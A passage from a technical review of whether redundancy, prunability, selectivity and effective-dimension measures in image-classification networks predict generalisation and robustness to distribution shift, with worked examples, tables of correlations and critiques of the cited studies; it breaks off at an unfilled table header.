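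The area also tracked overfitting within a training run. In an MNIST network, it began to fall when training loss and test loss started to diverge, so a developer might use it to decide when to stop training. Morcos and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.728 between area and test loss during training. They imply in the text that this figure comes from the MNIST network, but in the plot's caption they attribute it to a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Either way, many quantities drift in one direction during a run, so a correlation within one run is weaker evidence than a correlation across separately trained networks.

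### Prunability

Kuhn and colleagues tried to predict the generalisation gap, which is a network's error on test pictures minus its error on training pictures. This is different from predicting test accuracy, because a less accurate network can have a smaller gap. A network with 0% training error and 10% test error has a gap of 10 points, while one with 20% training error and 22% test error has a gap of 2 points.

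Their reason for expecting a link was a mathematical upper limit on the gap:

average gap ≤ √{[½(1 − r)‖w‖² + ln(m/δ) + ln c] / [2(m − 1)]}.

Here r is the fraction of weights removed at random, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, m is the number of training pictures, δ is the accepted probability that the limit fails, and c is the number of values of r tried. The limit falls as r rises, so a network that can lose more weights should have a smaller gap. For example, with 50,000 training pictures and a ‖w‖² of 500,000, removing half the weights gives a limit of about 112 points, and removing 90% gives about 50 points. The first limit is useless because no gap can exceed 100 points, and Kuhn and colleagues accept that the formula is too loose for many large networks. The formula also applies to randomly pruned copies with noise added to their weights, not to the intact network. They therefore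 treat it as motivation and rely on experiments for evidence.

They used 324 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, two for every combination of three widths, three depths, three dropout rates, three strengths of weight decay (an L2 penalty on large weights) and training with or without augmentation (random cropping, flipping and shifting of the pictures). The two networks in each combination had different random starting weights. They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which is the share of all network pairs that the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. Prunability scored 0.65, so it ranked about 82% of pairs correctly.

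They compared it with several other measures. Random weight perturbation, based on how much noise can be added to the weights before training loss rises by 10%, scored 0.43. Training loss summed over the whole run scored 0.71. The best measure, normalised margins, scored 0.81. It uses the distances between training pictures and the boundary with the next most likely class at each hidden layer. It has an advantage because the regression that combines these distances is fitted on networks whose gaps are already known.

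Kuhn and colleagues also calculated τ with only one setting varying at a time:

| What varies | Prunability | Random weight perturbation | Normalised margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All settings | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Dropout rate only | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Depth only | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Width only | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Augmentation only | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Weight decay only | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
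| Average of the five single settings | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Prunability predicts accuracy on ordinary test data well when models differ in dropout rate, weakly when they differ in depth or width, and not at all when they differ in augmentation or weight decay.

### Confounding by the training recipe

A single training setting can produce a high overall τ. Suppose three networks trained with dropout have small gaps and low prunability, while three trained without it have large gaps and high prunability. Within each group, prunability is unrelated to the gap. Of the 15 possible pairs, nine contain one network from each group, and the measure ranks all of these correctly. It ranks about half of the other six correctly by chance, so τ is about (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6.

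The 324 networks could have this problem because two thirds of all pairs have different dropout rates. If a higher rate always meant a smaller gap, ranking the networks by dropout rate would give a τ of 0.67 without any pruning. Other settings also affect the gap, so that assumption is too strong, but Jiang and colleagues found in a similar collection that the dropout rate ranked the gaps almost perfectly when nothing else varied, with a τ of 0.97. The figure of 0.70 for prunability in the dropout comparison does not resolve the problem. That comparison varies only dropout, which plausibly makes a network easier to prune and also tends to reduce the gap, so dropout could be causing both.

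Jiang and colleagues designed the one-setting-at-a-time comparison to expose such cases. They imagined a measure that reflects a network's depth perfectly but is otherwise random. Among their networks, it would score 0.362 overall but only 0.11 when averaged over the separate settings. Prunability falls similarly, from 0.65 to 0.22.

Prunability's scores may be low partly because some settings change the gap too little for any measure to rank the networks. None of the dozen measures that Kuhn and colleagues compared scored above 0.16 for width, 0.12 for augmentation or 0.09 for weight decay. To estimate the difficulty in their own collection, Jiang and colleagues added random noise of about two points to the true gaps and used the result as a predictor. Even this predictor scored only 0.36 for width and 0.39 for weight decay. Prunability's 0.16 for width is therefore better than it looks,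 but its zero for weight decay is still poor.

Kuhn and colleagues also applied conditional mutual information, a stricter test from the same framework. It measures how much prunability reduces the uncertainty about which of two networks has the smaller gap when up to two training settings are already known. The score ranges from 0, if prunability adds nothing, to 1, if it removes all the remaining uncertainty. The final score is the lowest across all choices of known settings. Prunability scored 0.032, random weight perturbation 0.023 and normalised margins 0.176. For comparison, predicting which of two equally likely answers is correct removes about 3% of the uncertainty if the predictions are right 60% of the time, and about 17% if they are right 74% of the time.

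Kuhn and colleagues concluded that a direct causal link to the gap was somewhat less likely for prunability than for margins. The low score does not rule out such a link. If the dropout rate nearly determined a network's prunability, measuring prunability would add little information once the rate was known, even if dropout helped by making networks tolerant to pruning.

Networks that differed only in width provide better evidence that prunability does more than detect dropout. As networks widen, test loss can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent. Among convolutional networks of 32 widths trained on CIFAR-100, prunability had a τ of 0.36 with test loss but only 0.13 with test error. Among ResNet-18s, the figures were 0.48 and 0.76. In the same ResNet-18 experiment, the measure based on total training loss had a τ of −0.94 with test error, although its τ with the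 gap had been +0.71 among the 324 networks. A strong correlation in one collection of networks can therefore have the opposite sign in another, particularly when the outcome changes from gap to error.

### Stricter tests of generalisation measures

Averages can hide such reversals. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue that a theory of generalisation is only as good as its worst prediction, so researchers should judge a measure by the change in settings where it does worst. They trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs. By this standard, no measure did better than chance, and each was wrong every time for at least one kind of change. Most measures predicted the effects of changing the amount of training data well, but all did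 poorly on changes in width and depth.

The worst-case standard suits a search for the cause of good generalisation. It may be too strict for a developer who only wants to choose among a few learning rates, since a measure can be useful for that and fail elsewhere. Predicting accuracy under distribution shift is more like searching for the cause, because a developer would want the measure to work for networks trained in different ways.

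Measures can also change when performance hardly does. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50s on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and tracked the path norm, a measure based on the sizes of weights along paths through the network. With one common training algorithm, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell as they added training data. With another algorithm at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and did not fall steadily. Reducing the learning rate tenfold raised it above 100,000. Test error barely changed. They recommend that anyone proposing a measure check it for this kind of fragility.

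Their main examples are norms and theoretical bounds, but prunability may share the weakness, because it depends on the sizes of weights. In a ReLU network, one can multiply all the weights into a unit by 10 and divide all those out of it by 10 without changing the output. The outgoing weights are then more likely to be among the smallest in the network, which pruning removes first. An ablation curve would stay the same, because setting the unit's activation to zero has the same effect before and after the change.

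### The dispute over selective units

Class selectivity is a poor guide to how much a unit matters for overall accuracy. Morcos and colleagues found weak and negative correlations between the two. They suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying such units to understand a network could mislead researchers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy hides what these units do.

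One of their networks, an AlexNet, sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene and had a unit that responded to beds. Ablating this unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, ablation lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and the largest drop was 50 points. Ablating more selective units tended to cause a larger drop in the worst-affected class.

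Each class had only 200 test pictures, so looking for the worst of 365 classes will turn up some large accuracy losses by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions in the layer, each a mixture of many units. This caused smaller worst-class losses than removing individual units, which suggests that the units do specialise. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class cut its accuracy by about 28 points on average, while removing five random units made almost no difference.

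The two groups' results are compatible, and Zhou and colleagues confirmed the earlier finding about overall accuracy. But their reply shows that ablation curves based on average accuracy can hide heavy losses in a few classes, as the average did in the probe tests by Nanda and colleagues. Researchers who report such curves should therefore also report accuracy for each class.

Ablation also cannot show whether a network could have done without selective units, because the rest of the network learned to work with them. To address this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised selectivity. Penalising it raised a ResNet-18's test accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by more than two points. On CIFAR-10, they could reduce a ResNet-20's average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without changing its accuracy, and when they reduced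 it by a factor of about 20, the network lost around two points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tried. A trained network may thus rely on a selective bed unit even though a different network could recognise bedrooms without one. Average selectivity is also an unreliable predictor of test accuracy, because it can change a great deal while accuracy stays the same.

Leavitt and Morcos report that Kanda and colleagues replicated the original selectivity finding in 2020. Amjad and colleagues had confirmed it in 2018 when they ablated one unit at a time, but when they ablated units cumulatively, the results suggested that selectivity was beneficial. Redundancy may explain the difference, because removing a single unit can have little effect if other units can compensate for its loss.

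### Redundant copies in wide networks

Widening a network often keeps reducing its test error even after it labels every training picture correctly. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) suggest that redundancy causes this improvement, with the extra units acting as noisy copies of existing ones and the readout averaging out the noise.

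They tested this by keeping a random subset of units in the penultimate layer of a wide network and setting the rest to zero, without retraining. They repeated this with 500 random subsets of each size. Above a certain size, the test error followed

error(k) − error∞ ≈ A/√k,

where k is the number of units kept, A is a constant and error∞ is the error of 20 of the widest networks voting together. Keeping four times as many units therefore halves the excess error. The average of independent measurements becomes more precise at the same rate, which is why Doimo and colleagues interpret large subsets as separate noisy estimates of the same features.

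Two further checks supported this interpretation. Weighted sums of the activations in a large enough subset of units reproduced the whole layer almost perfectly, and the small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated. The subset needed about 100 of the 512 units in a CIFAR-10 network and about 200 of 1,024 in a CIFAR-100 network, so each layer contained roughly five copies of the necessary information. These layers had both duplication and ablation tolerance, because the original readout still worked after most of the units were removed.

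The timing during training fits the proposed mechanism. One network reached zero training error after about 160 epochs (passes through the training pictures). Over the next 20 epochs, subsets of 128 and 256 units also reached zero training error, and the whole network's test error fell slightly. The training recipe stayed the same throughout, but the further training could have reduced the subsets' training error and the network's test error separately. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) restates this account of wide networks but does not independently replicate the result.

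The copies did not appear when Doimo and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 design without weight decay, even though its last layer was just as wide. The copies also seem to depend on the capacity of the whole network, because widening the earlier layers produced redundancy in the last layer even when its own width stayed the same. Widening only the last layer of a narrow network did not reduce its test error. Kuhn and colleagues found no relationship between prunability and the gap when only weight decay varied, so a measure based on weights throughout the network may not reflect a setting that matters greatly for copies in the last layer.

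The mechanism also failed to appear on ImageNet. Doimo and colleagues widened the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 to 8,192 units, four times the usual number, but the network still mislabelled about 8% of its training pictures. Even 4,096 of the units could not reproduce the whole layer, although much smaller subsets did so on CIFAR-10. Nanda and colleagues measured high redundancy in a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, but this does not contradict the ImageNet result because they trained new probes for only ten classes. When a network has not fully fit a large and varied training set, extra units may still be learning new features instead of duplicating existing ones.

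## Why might spread protect against shifted inputs, and where does the reasoning fail?

Spreading a decision across many units could protect it from shifted inputs, just as averaging the readings of many thermometers reduces the effect of a faulty one. This reasoning works if the shift disturbs the units independently, but fails if many of them depend on the same feature of the picture. It also doesn't account for the possibility that redundancy can change without any change in the network's answers.

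### Averaging out a disturbance

Suppose n units all measure the same evidence for a label, and the readout takes their mean. A shift adds a random disturbance to each activation, with an average of zero and a variance of σ², and the disturbances of any two units have a correlation of r. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances. Here there are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², and dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

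[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²(r + (1 − r)/n).

With 100 units and independent disturbances (r = 0), the variance falls to 0.01σ². With r = 0.5 it is 0.505σ², about the same as with two independent units, and adding more units cannot bring it below 0.5σ² because the part of the disturbance that the units share does not average out. With r = 0.1 the variance is 0.109σ², about the same as with nine independent units.

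If the undisturbed margin equals σ and the disturbances are normally distributed, a classifier with a single unit has its label flipped 16% of the time. With 100 units, the label almost never flips if r is 0, but it flips 8% of the time if r is 0.5.

The formula also assumes that the disturbances average to zero. Fog lowers the contrast of a whole picture, so it may weaken most units at once. If every unit's output falls by 0.3, the mean also falls by 0.3, no matter how many units there are.

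The effect of redundancy also depends on the readout weights. Suppose the earlier network outputs 2u and each unit has an independent disturbance with variance σ². A single unit with a weight of 2 gives the output a variance of 4σ². Two copies with weights of 1 each halve this to 2σ², but two copies with weights of 51 and −49 raise it to 5,002σ², because each disturbance is multiplied by its own unit's weight before the disturbances are added.

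Exact copies cannot average out a change in the picture because they compute the same activation from the same pixels, so any change disturbs them equally and r is 1. They help only with disturbances that arise inside the network, such as ablation or dropout. Units can average out noise in a picture only if they draw on different evidence, such as fur in different patches. Doimo and colleagues found nearly uncorrelated errors among the noisy copies in wide networks, as the averaging argument requires. But they used ordinary CIFAR pictures, and a shift could add disturbances that the copies share.

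### Many copies of one cue

A cue is any property of a picture that helps predict its label. In Waterbirds, both the bird and the background are cues. Suppose two networks have 100 units each, and every unit responds to one of these cues. A unit adds 0.05 to the waterbird margin if its cue suggests a waterbird and subtracts 0.05 if its cue suggests a landbird. In network A, 80 units respond to the background and 20 to the bird. In network B, the numbers are reversed.

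| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin for a waterbird on water | 5 | 5 |
| The same after losing any 30 units | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Margin for a waterbird on land | −3 | 3 |

Suppose every training picture has a matching background. On these pictures, the two networks have the same accuracy and the same ablation curve. Importance is even across units in both, with a participation ratio of 100 and a Gini coefficient of 0. Their units also look equally duplicated, because the bird and background always match, so all 100 activations are perfectly correlated. But when a waterbird appears on land, network A classifies it as a landbird, while network B classifies it correctly. Network A's redundancy preserves the mistake, because it would have to lose more than 60 of its 80 background units before the bird units could outweigh those remaining.

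Ablation removes a few units at a time, while a new background changes all 80 background units together. Many copies of one cue therefore protect a decision against ablation but not against a shift that breaks the cue. Protection against the shift requires different cues that are unlikely to fail at once. It is hard to tell different cues from copies using a measure computed on familiar pictures, because cues that agree in the training data look like copies. In the real Waterbirds training set, the bird and the background match in 95% of pictures, and their correlation is about 0.87.

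### Why training may settle on one cue

Networks trained in the standard way often rely on the simplest cue, a tendency known as simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that cue alone. They built datasets that combined simple and complex cues, including one with a single simple cue and 249 complex ones, any one of which was enough to predict every label. Scrambling all 249 complex cues had no effect on the performance of a network with 2,000 hidden units, while scrambling the simple cue reduced it to chance.

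The same happened with pictures that had a handwritten digit in the top half and a CIFAR-10 vehicle in the bottom half. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard networks trained on these pictures relied only on the digits and reached 100% accuracy, although one of them reached 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone. In a further test, the simple cue was right 95% of the time and the complex cues were always right. The networks still used only the simple cue and scored about 95% on test data.

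Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem about a network with one hidden layer of k units, trained on data where two inputs each predict the label perfectly but one needs a more complex boundary. Under certain conditions on the starting weights and the amount of data, every hidden unit ends up with a weight of about 2/√k, positive or negative, on the simple input and almost no weight on the complex one. The readout weights all have a size of 1/√k, so the active units contribute almost equally. The decision is therefore spread about as evenly as possible, even though it all depends on the simple input.

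Later theory supports this picture for small networks. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) established simplicity bias using a more general definition of a feature. According to *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024), a network can effectively forget its other features if the simple ones can classify the whole training set.

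Gradient starvation offers one explanation. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient from each picture is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. In a two-class task, p starts near 0.5. If a quickly learned cue raises it to 0.99, the gradient shrinks to about a fiftieth of its original size, which leaves little to drive the learning of any other cue in the same picture.

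*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines it more broadly, so that feature i starves feature j if strengthening i reduces the trained network's response to j. The paper proves that this happens between two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled. The proof covers only two-class tasks and networks simplified to behave linearly in their weights.

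The paper also includes an example with points on a plane. Moving the two classes slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, was enough to make a network with 500 hidden units ignore the vertical direction. Dropout and weight decay did not restore the network's use of that direction. Dropout may have failed because it hides units but not cues, so the remaining units can still use the horizontal direction. A penalty on the size of the network's outputs did restore use of the vertical direction, presumably because it kept the network from becoming so confident that learning stopped.

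Starvation is not always harmful. *Gradient Starvation* points out that ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature still works on the test data. Relying on a single feature is a weakness only when the shift makes that feature unreliable.

Training more networks does not necessarily make a classifier use more cues. When Shah and colleagues combined the predictions of several independently trained networks, performance improved somewhat, but the combination still used none of the complex cues. Such a combination could keep working without one of its networks, but it would still fail if the simple cue changed.

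### Cues the readout neglects

A network can also learn several cues and still depend on one, because the readout determines how much each cue counts. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how many birds appeared on matching backgrounds. They tested each network on ordinary Waterbirds pictures and on the same birds against plain grey. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, which is the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy for ordinary pictures, and the bird type with the lower accuracy for grey ones.

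| Training pictures with a matching background | Worst group, ordinary pictures | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without mismatches could recognise the birds once the background was removed. The networks had started from ImageNet weights, which may have helped, but Kirichenko and colleagues report similar results on other datasets without ImageNet weights. They also found that a network's score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird and the background alone. Networks A and B follow the same pattern, in which a strong background signal can outweigh a correct bird signal.

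They then replaced the readout with one trained on a small set of held-out pictures in which all four combinations were equally common. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The rest of the network stayed the same, so its features already contained the information needed to recognise the birds.

This seems to conflict with the results on simplicity bias, but Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the two-part picture experiment and found conditions under which the two agree. When the digit in the top half always matched the label, the original network scored 0% on the worst group. A new readout recovered the bottom half well when that half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or truck. When the digit matched in only 99% of training pictures, the new readout recovered the vehicles well too. Networks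 therefore seem most likely to lose a cue entirely when a much simpler one is perfectly reliable in training.

Retraining the readout does not fix every failure under distribution shift. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it could improve accuracy on the worst group but remained susceptible to misleading correlations. Kirichenko and colleagues themselves found that reducing an ImageNet network's reliance on backgrounds improved accuracy on ImageNet-R only slightly, since paintings and toys differ from photographs in much more than their backgrounds.

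These results make it harder to predict robustness from redundancy. A network can hold a spare cue that does not affect its current decisions, and an ablation test would not detect it. Training a new probe on familiar pictures also does little to favor the spare cue, because both cues predict the label in those pictures. The repair worked because the new training pictures broke the link between bird and background, and a developer who does not know what the shift will be may not have such pictures.

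### Changing redundancy without changing the function

Redundancy can change while a network's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a network labels a picture "cat" when u − 0.6 is positive, where u is the output of one unit. If u is 1 for some picture, the score is 0.4, and removing the unit lowers it to −0.6 and changes the label. If four copies of the unit replace it, each with a weight of 0.25, the score is still u − 0.6 for every picture. Removing one copy now lowers the score only to 0.75 − 0.6, or 0.15, so the label stays the same. The participation ratio has risen from 1 to 4.

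The two networks give the same answer on every input, so they have the same accuracy under every shift. Constructions by Casper and colleagues show that the same kind of change is possible for whole layers. Comparing only networks of equal width does not avoid the problem. Adding three units with zero weights to the original network gives both networks four units, but losing one unit at random then changes the original network's label a quarter of the time and never changes the other's.

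No such measure can determine robustness by itself. The four copies change a network's redundancy without changing its robustness, and networks A and B have the same redundancy on familiar pictures but differ in robustness. A measure could still correlate with robustness among networks trained in similar ways if whatever makes training produce redundant units also tends to produce a more robust function, but this would have to be tested empirically.

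Researchers had a similar argument about flat minima. Training ends near a minimum, a setting of the weights at which the loss is lower than at nearby settings. The minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss and sharp if they raise it a lot. Many researchers had linked flat minima to good performance on new data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that one can make a ReLU network's minimum arbitrarily sharp, by several common definitions, without changing what the network computes.

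Two settings of a unit's weights can compute the same function but differ greatly in their sensitivity to changes in the incoming weight. With incoming and outgoing weights of 1, a unit turns an input of 1 into an output of 1, and raising the incoming weight by 0.1 raises the output to 1.1. With weights of 0.1 and 10, the output is still 1, but the same change raises it to 2. Similarly, copying units can change a network's ablation curve without changing the function it computes.

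Dinh and colleagues accepted that, among the minima that standard training finds, flatter ones had tended to do better on new data, but they objected to using flatness as an explanation without specifying how the network is parameterised. Other researchers then proposed definitions of sharpness that rescaling the weights cannot change. However, *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) reports that sharpness, even under these definitions, tracked training settings such as the learning rate better than it tracked performance on new data. In several cases, sharper minima had lower error under distribution shift. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) also reports that networks on synthetic tasks can be sharp or flat and still generalise perfectly.

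Counting exact copies as one unit would remove the most obvious flaw in a redundancy measure. The measure would still need testing, because it might reflect the training recipe more than the network's robustness.

### A theory of optimal redundancy

Bi, Zhu and Calhoun (2025) argue in *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* that redundancy stabilises learning and that networks generalise best at an intermediate level of it, which they call R*. A layer with too little redundancy has no backups when noise corrupts some of its units, while a layer with too much can hold little information about the task because its units repeat one another.

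Redundancy here is the distance between the joint distribution of a layer's activations and the distribution they would have if they were independent. One version is ΣH(Zᵢ) − H(Z), where H is entropy, Zᵢ is the activation of one unit and Z is the whole layer. It is zero only when the units are independent.

The experiments use a simpler version based on PCA, which measures only duplication. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the effective number of directions to the number of units, where the effective number is the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares. For example, a layer of 100 units whose variance is spread equally over four directions has a redundancy of 0.96.

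The mathematics does not establish that an optimal level of redundancy exists. The first theorem assumes that reconstruction error falls and then rises as redundancy increases, which is the pattern it is meant to explain. The second assumes that the task error lies above the curve for robustness to noise and below the curve for information capacity, but the supporting lemmas put the noise curve above the capacity curve.

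Correcting the order would not complete the proof, because an error can stay between two such curves without having a minimum in the middle. For example, as redundancy increases, the lower curve could rise from 0.1 to 0.3 and the upper curve could fall from 0.6 to 0.4. An error that falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.35 stays between them and is lowest at maximum redundancy.

Bi and colleagues tested the theory on masked autoencoders, networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures. They hid 75% of each picture and added a penalty on redundancy to the usual loss. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe for CIFAR-100 on its features:

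| Penalty on redundancy | Redundancy | Reconstruction loss | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.0293 | 35.6% |
| Weak | 0.96 | 0.0293 | 36.3% |
| Medium | 0.51 | 0.0297 | 41.4% |
| Strong | 0.19 | 0.0315 | 39.6% |

Accuracy peaks at intermediate redundancy, as the theory predicts, but the evidence comes from only four training runs. Only one of them, which scored 1.8 points below the best, suggests that too little redundancy is harmful. That network was also the worst at reconstructing images, so the strong penalty on redundancy may have hurt it in some way other than by reducing redundancy.

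The larger difference counts against the simple claim that redundancy helps. The network scored 5.8 points higher when a penalty reduced its redundancy from 0.96 to 0.51. Bi and colleagues suggest that learning naturally settles near the optimum, R*, but ordinary training ended at 0.96. They do not present this optimum as universal, because they expect that methods which train networks to tell examples apart may still benefit from minimising redundancy.

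This theory's argument about backups is a version of the averaging argument and has the same gap. It covers noise that corrupts some units and leaves others intact, but not a shift that moves them all together. The experiment measures how well a new probe classifies CIFAR-100 images, and Bi and colleagues did not test any of the four networks under distribution shift, so the gap remains.

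## Do the measures predict accuracy on shifted data?

Ablation tolerance and evenness remain largely untested as predictors of accuracy under distribution shift. The closest studies, published between 2023 and 2026, measure other properties in trained networks, namely how many directions a layer's activations use, how much of its range each unit uses, which connections carry a decision, and how similar the layers are to one another. The evidence is most detailed for the number of directions, which is roughly the opposite of duplication. This evidence suggests that networks with more duplication transfer worse to new classes. On altered pictures of familiar classes, ordinary test accuracy was a better predictor than the number of directions.

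### Dimension and unfamiliar classes

Chou and colleagues trained several hundred networks from scratch on CIFAR-10. For each architecture and training algorithm, they trained up to 48 networks by combining four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. All the networks exceeded 99% accuracy on the training images and scored between 88% and 95% on ordinary test images. They then froze each network, trained a linear probe on CIFAR-100, and checked which measures computed from CIFAR-10 alone correlated with the probe's accuracy.

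Their main markers come from a theory of how easily a flat boundary can separate classes. In the penultimate layer, the activations for all cat pictures form one cloud of points and those for all dog pictures form another. If one projects both clouds at random into a space with fewer dimensions, a flat boundary may or may not still separate them. The critical number is the smallest number of dimensions at which it does so at least half the time:

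N_crit = P × D / [Ψ × (1 + 1/R²)].

P is the number of classes, and R is the spread of each cloud relative to its centre. D is the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which each cloud varies, with extra weight on the points that matter most for the boundary. Ψ is the utility, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a network compresses its clouds without making them easier to separate. With P = 2, R = 1, Ψ = 0.9 and D = 9, the critical number is 10, and halving D halves it to 5.

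A low effective dimension therefore makes familiar classes easier to separate, but among these networks it was correlated with worse performance on new classes. The table shows the correlations Chou and colleagues found between each marker and probe accuracy in networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training algorithm.

| Architecture | Ordinary test accuracy | Effective dimension | Utility | Sparsity | Neural collapse |
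|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| VGG-19 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.60 | −0.50 |
| MobileNet | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.71 | −0.33 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.78 | −0.27 |

For every architecture, effective dimension predicted accuracy on shifted data better than ordinary accuracy did. One sentence in the conference presentation states that larger values indicate failure, but this must be a slip, because the correlations beside it are positive and the paper links lower values to worse transfer throughout.

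The neural collapse marker compares the variation within classes to the variation between them, so a smaller value means tighter clusters. Its correlation changed sign between architectures, so the marker is useless unless the pattern for a given architecture is already known. Sparsity did better in these five cases than the paper's description of it as weak and inconsistent suggests, though its correlation fell to zero in another. It is unclear what a high sparsity value means. The formula gives the share of activations that are not zero, so a high value should mean that many units are active, but according to the accompanying text it means that many are silent. If the formula is right, networks with more active units tended to transfer better.

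The participation ratio, computed here within each class, is a simpler measure of dimension that does not take the boundary into account. Chou and colleagues describe it as a strong predictor for all architectures, and numerical rank, another count of directions, as a weak one for VGG-19. But their chart shows correlations on VGG-19 of 0.24 for the participation ratio and 0.69 for numerical rank, so the chart's labels for these two measures are probably swapped. If they are, the participation ratio's correlations in the five cases ranged from 0.59 to 0.82, somewhat lower than those of effective dimension.

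Chou and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second training algorithm, other sizes of ResNet and VGG, and small ImageNet pictures as the new task. Over all 16 combinations, the correlation for effective dimension stayed between 0.62 and 0.95. The correlation for ordinary accuracy ranged from −0.96 to 0.76 and was negative in nine combinations. In four, it was −0.87 or lower, so accuracy was about as informative as dimension, but networks that did better on CIFAR-10 generally did worse on the new task. The main advantage of effective dimension is therefore that its correlation stayed positive. A developer with only CIFAR-10 pictures could not know whether to prefer the more accurate network or the less accurate one.

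This bears on redundancy because effective dimension and duplication are nearly opposites. If the activations for cat pictures vary in only a few directions, a few units are enough to reproduce how all the others vary from one cat to the next. Networks with more of this duplication transferred worse, which fits Bi and colleagues' experiment, where penalising redundancy improved a probe's accuracy. Doimo and colleagues found that copies accompany lower test error in wide networks, but they tested familiar classes, so the results don't conflict. Averaging several copies of a feature can make predictions of familiar labels more reliable without helping the network recognise new objects.

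Chou and colleagues interpret low dimension and low utility as overspecialisation, in which a network relies on few features and uses them inefficiently. They connect this to shortcut learning but leave a rigorous link to future work. The earlier studies they cite give mixed evidence. One found that networks with a low dimension in their final layers did better on ordinary tests, and another found that collapsed features can carry over to new classes if the network was trained on enough classes. A third found that encouraging varied, uncorrelated features improved performance under shift.

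A higher dimension is a good sign only among networks that have already learned the familiar task about equally well, since untrained networks have a very high dimension and generalise poorly. The training recipe could also be a common cause, as it could for prunability. The networks behind each correlation differ in learning rate and weight decay, and a setting that compresses the clouds might harm transfer in some other way. With three seeds per setting, the 48 networks represent only 16 recipes, so the paper's very small p-values overstate the independent evidence.

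### Choosing between published models

A harder test used networks that other people had trained. The software library PyTorch offers two sets of trained weights for many ImageNet architectures, and the second set has higher ImageNet accuracy. For 20 architectures, Chou and colleagues tried to predict which set would do better when a linear probe used its features for nine other tasks, including classifying flowers, cars, aircraft, pets and skin lesions. They made a prediction only if one set had both higher effective dimension and higher utility, each by more than the combined standard errors of the estimates.

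The markers were right in 73.02% of comparisons, while choosing the set with higher ImageNet accuracy was right in 37.22%. The first figure is 92 correct out of 126, which corresponds to 14 architectures and nine tasks. The second matches 67 out of 180, or all 20 architectures, so the two percentages cover different comparisons. The paper's text refers to 15 architectures, and the conference presentation includes a fifteenth, ResNeXt, with five correct predictions out of nine. Adding it would lower the markers' result to 71.9%.

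Choosing the set with higher ImageNet accuracy is right in only 37% of the 180 comparisons, so always choosing the set with lower accuracy would be right in about 63%. On the 126 comparisons for which the markers yielded a prediction, this simple rule would be right 85 times, or 67.5%. The markers were right in only seven more comparisons than the rule, and all seven come from one architecture, WideResNet-50-2. It was the only one of the 14 architectures for which the markers pointed to the set with higher ImageNet accuracy, and they were right on eight of nine tasks.

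The next table shows that case alongside a typical success and the worst failure. Accuracies are percentages, and those for flowers, aircraft and pets come from linear probes.

| Network and weights | Effective dimension | ImageNet | Flowers | Aircraft | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
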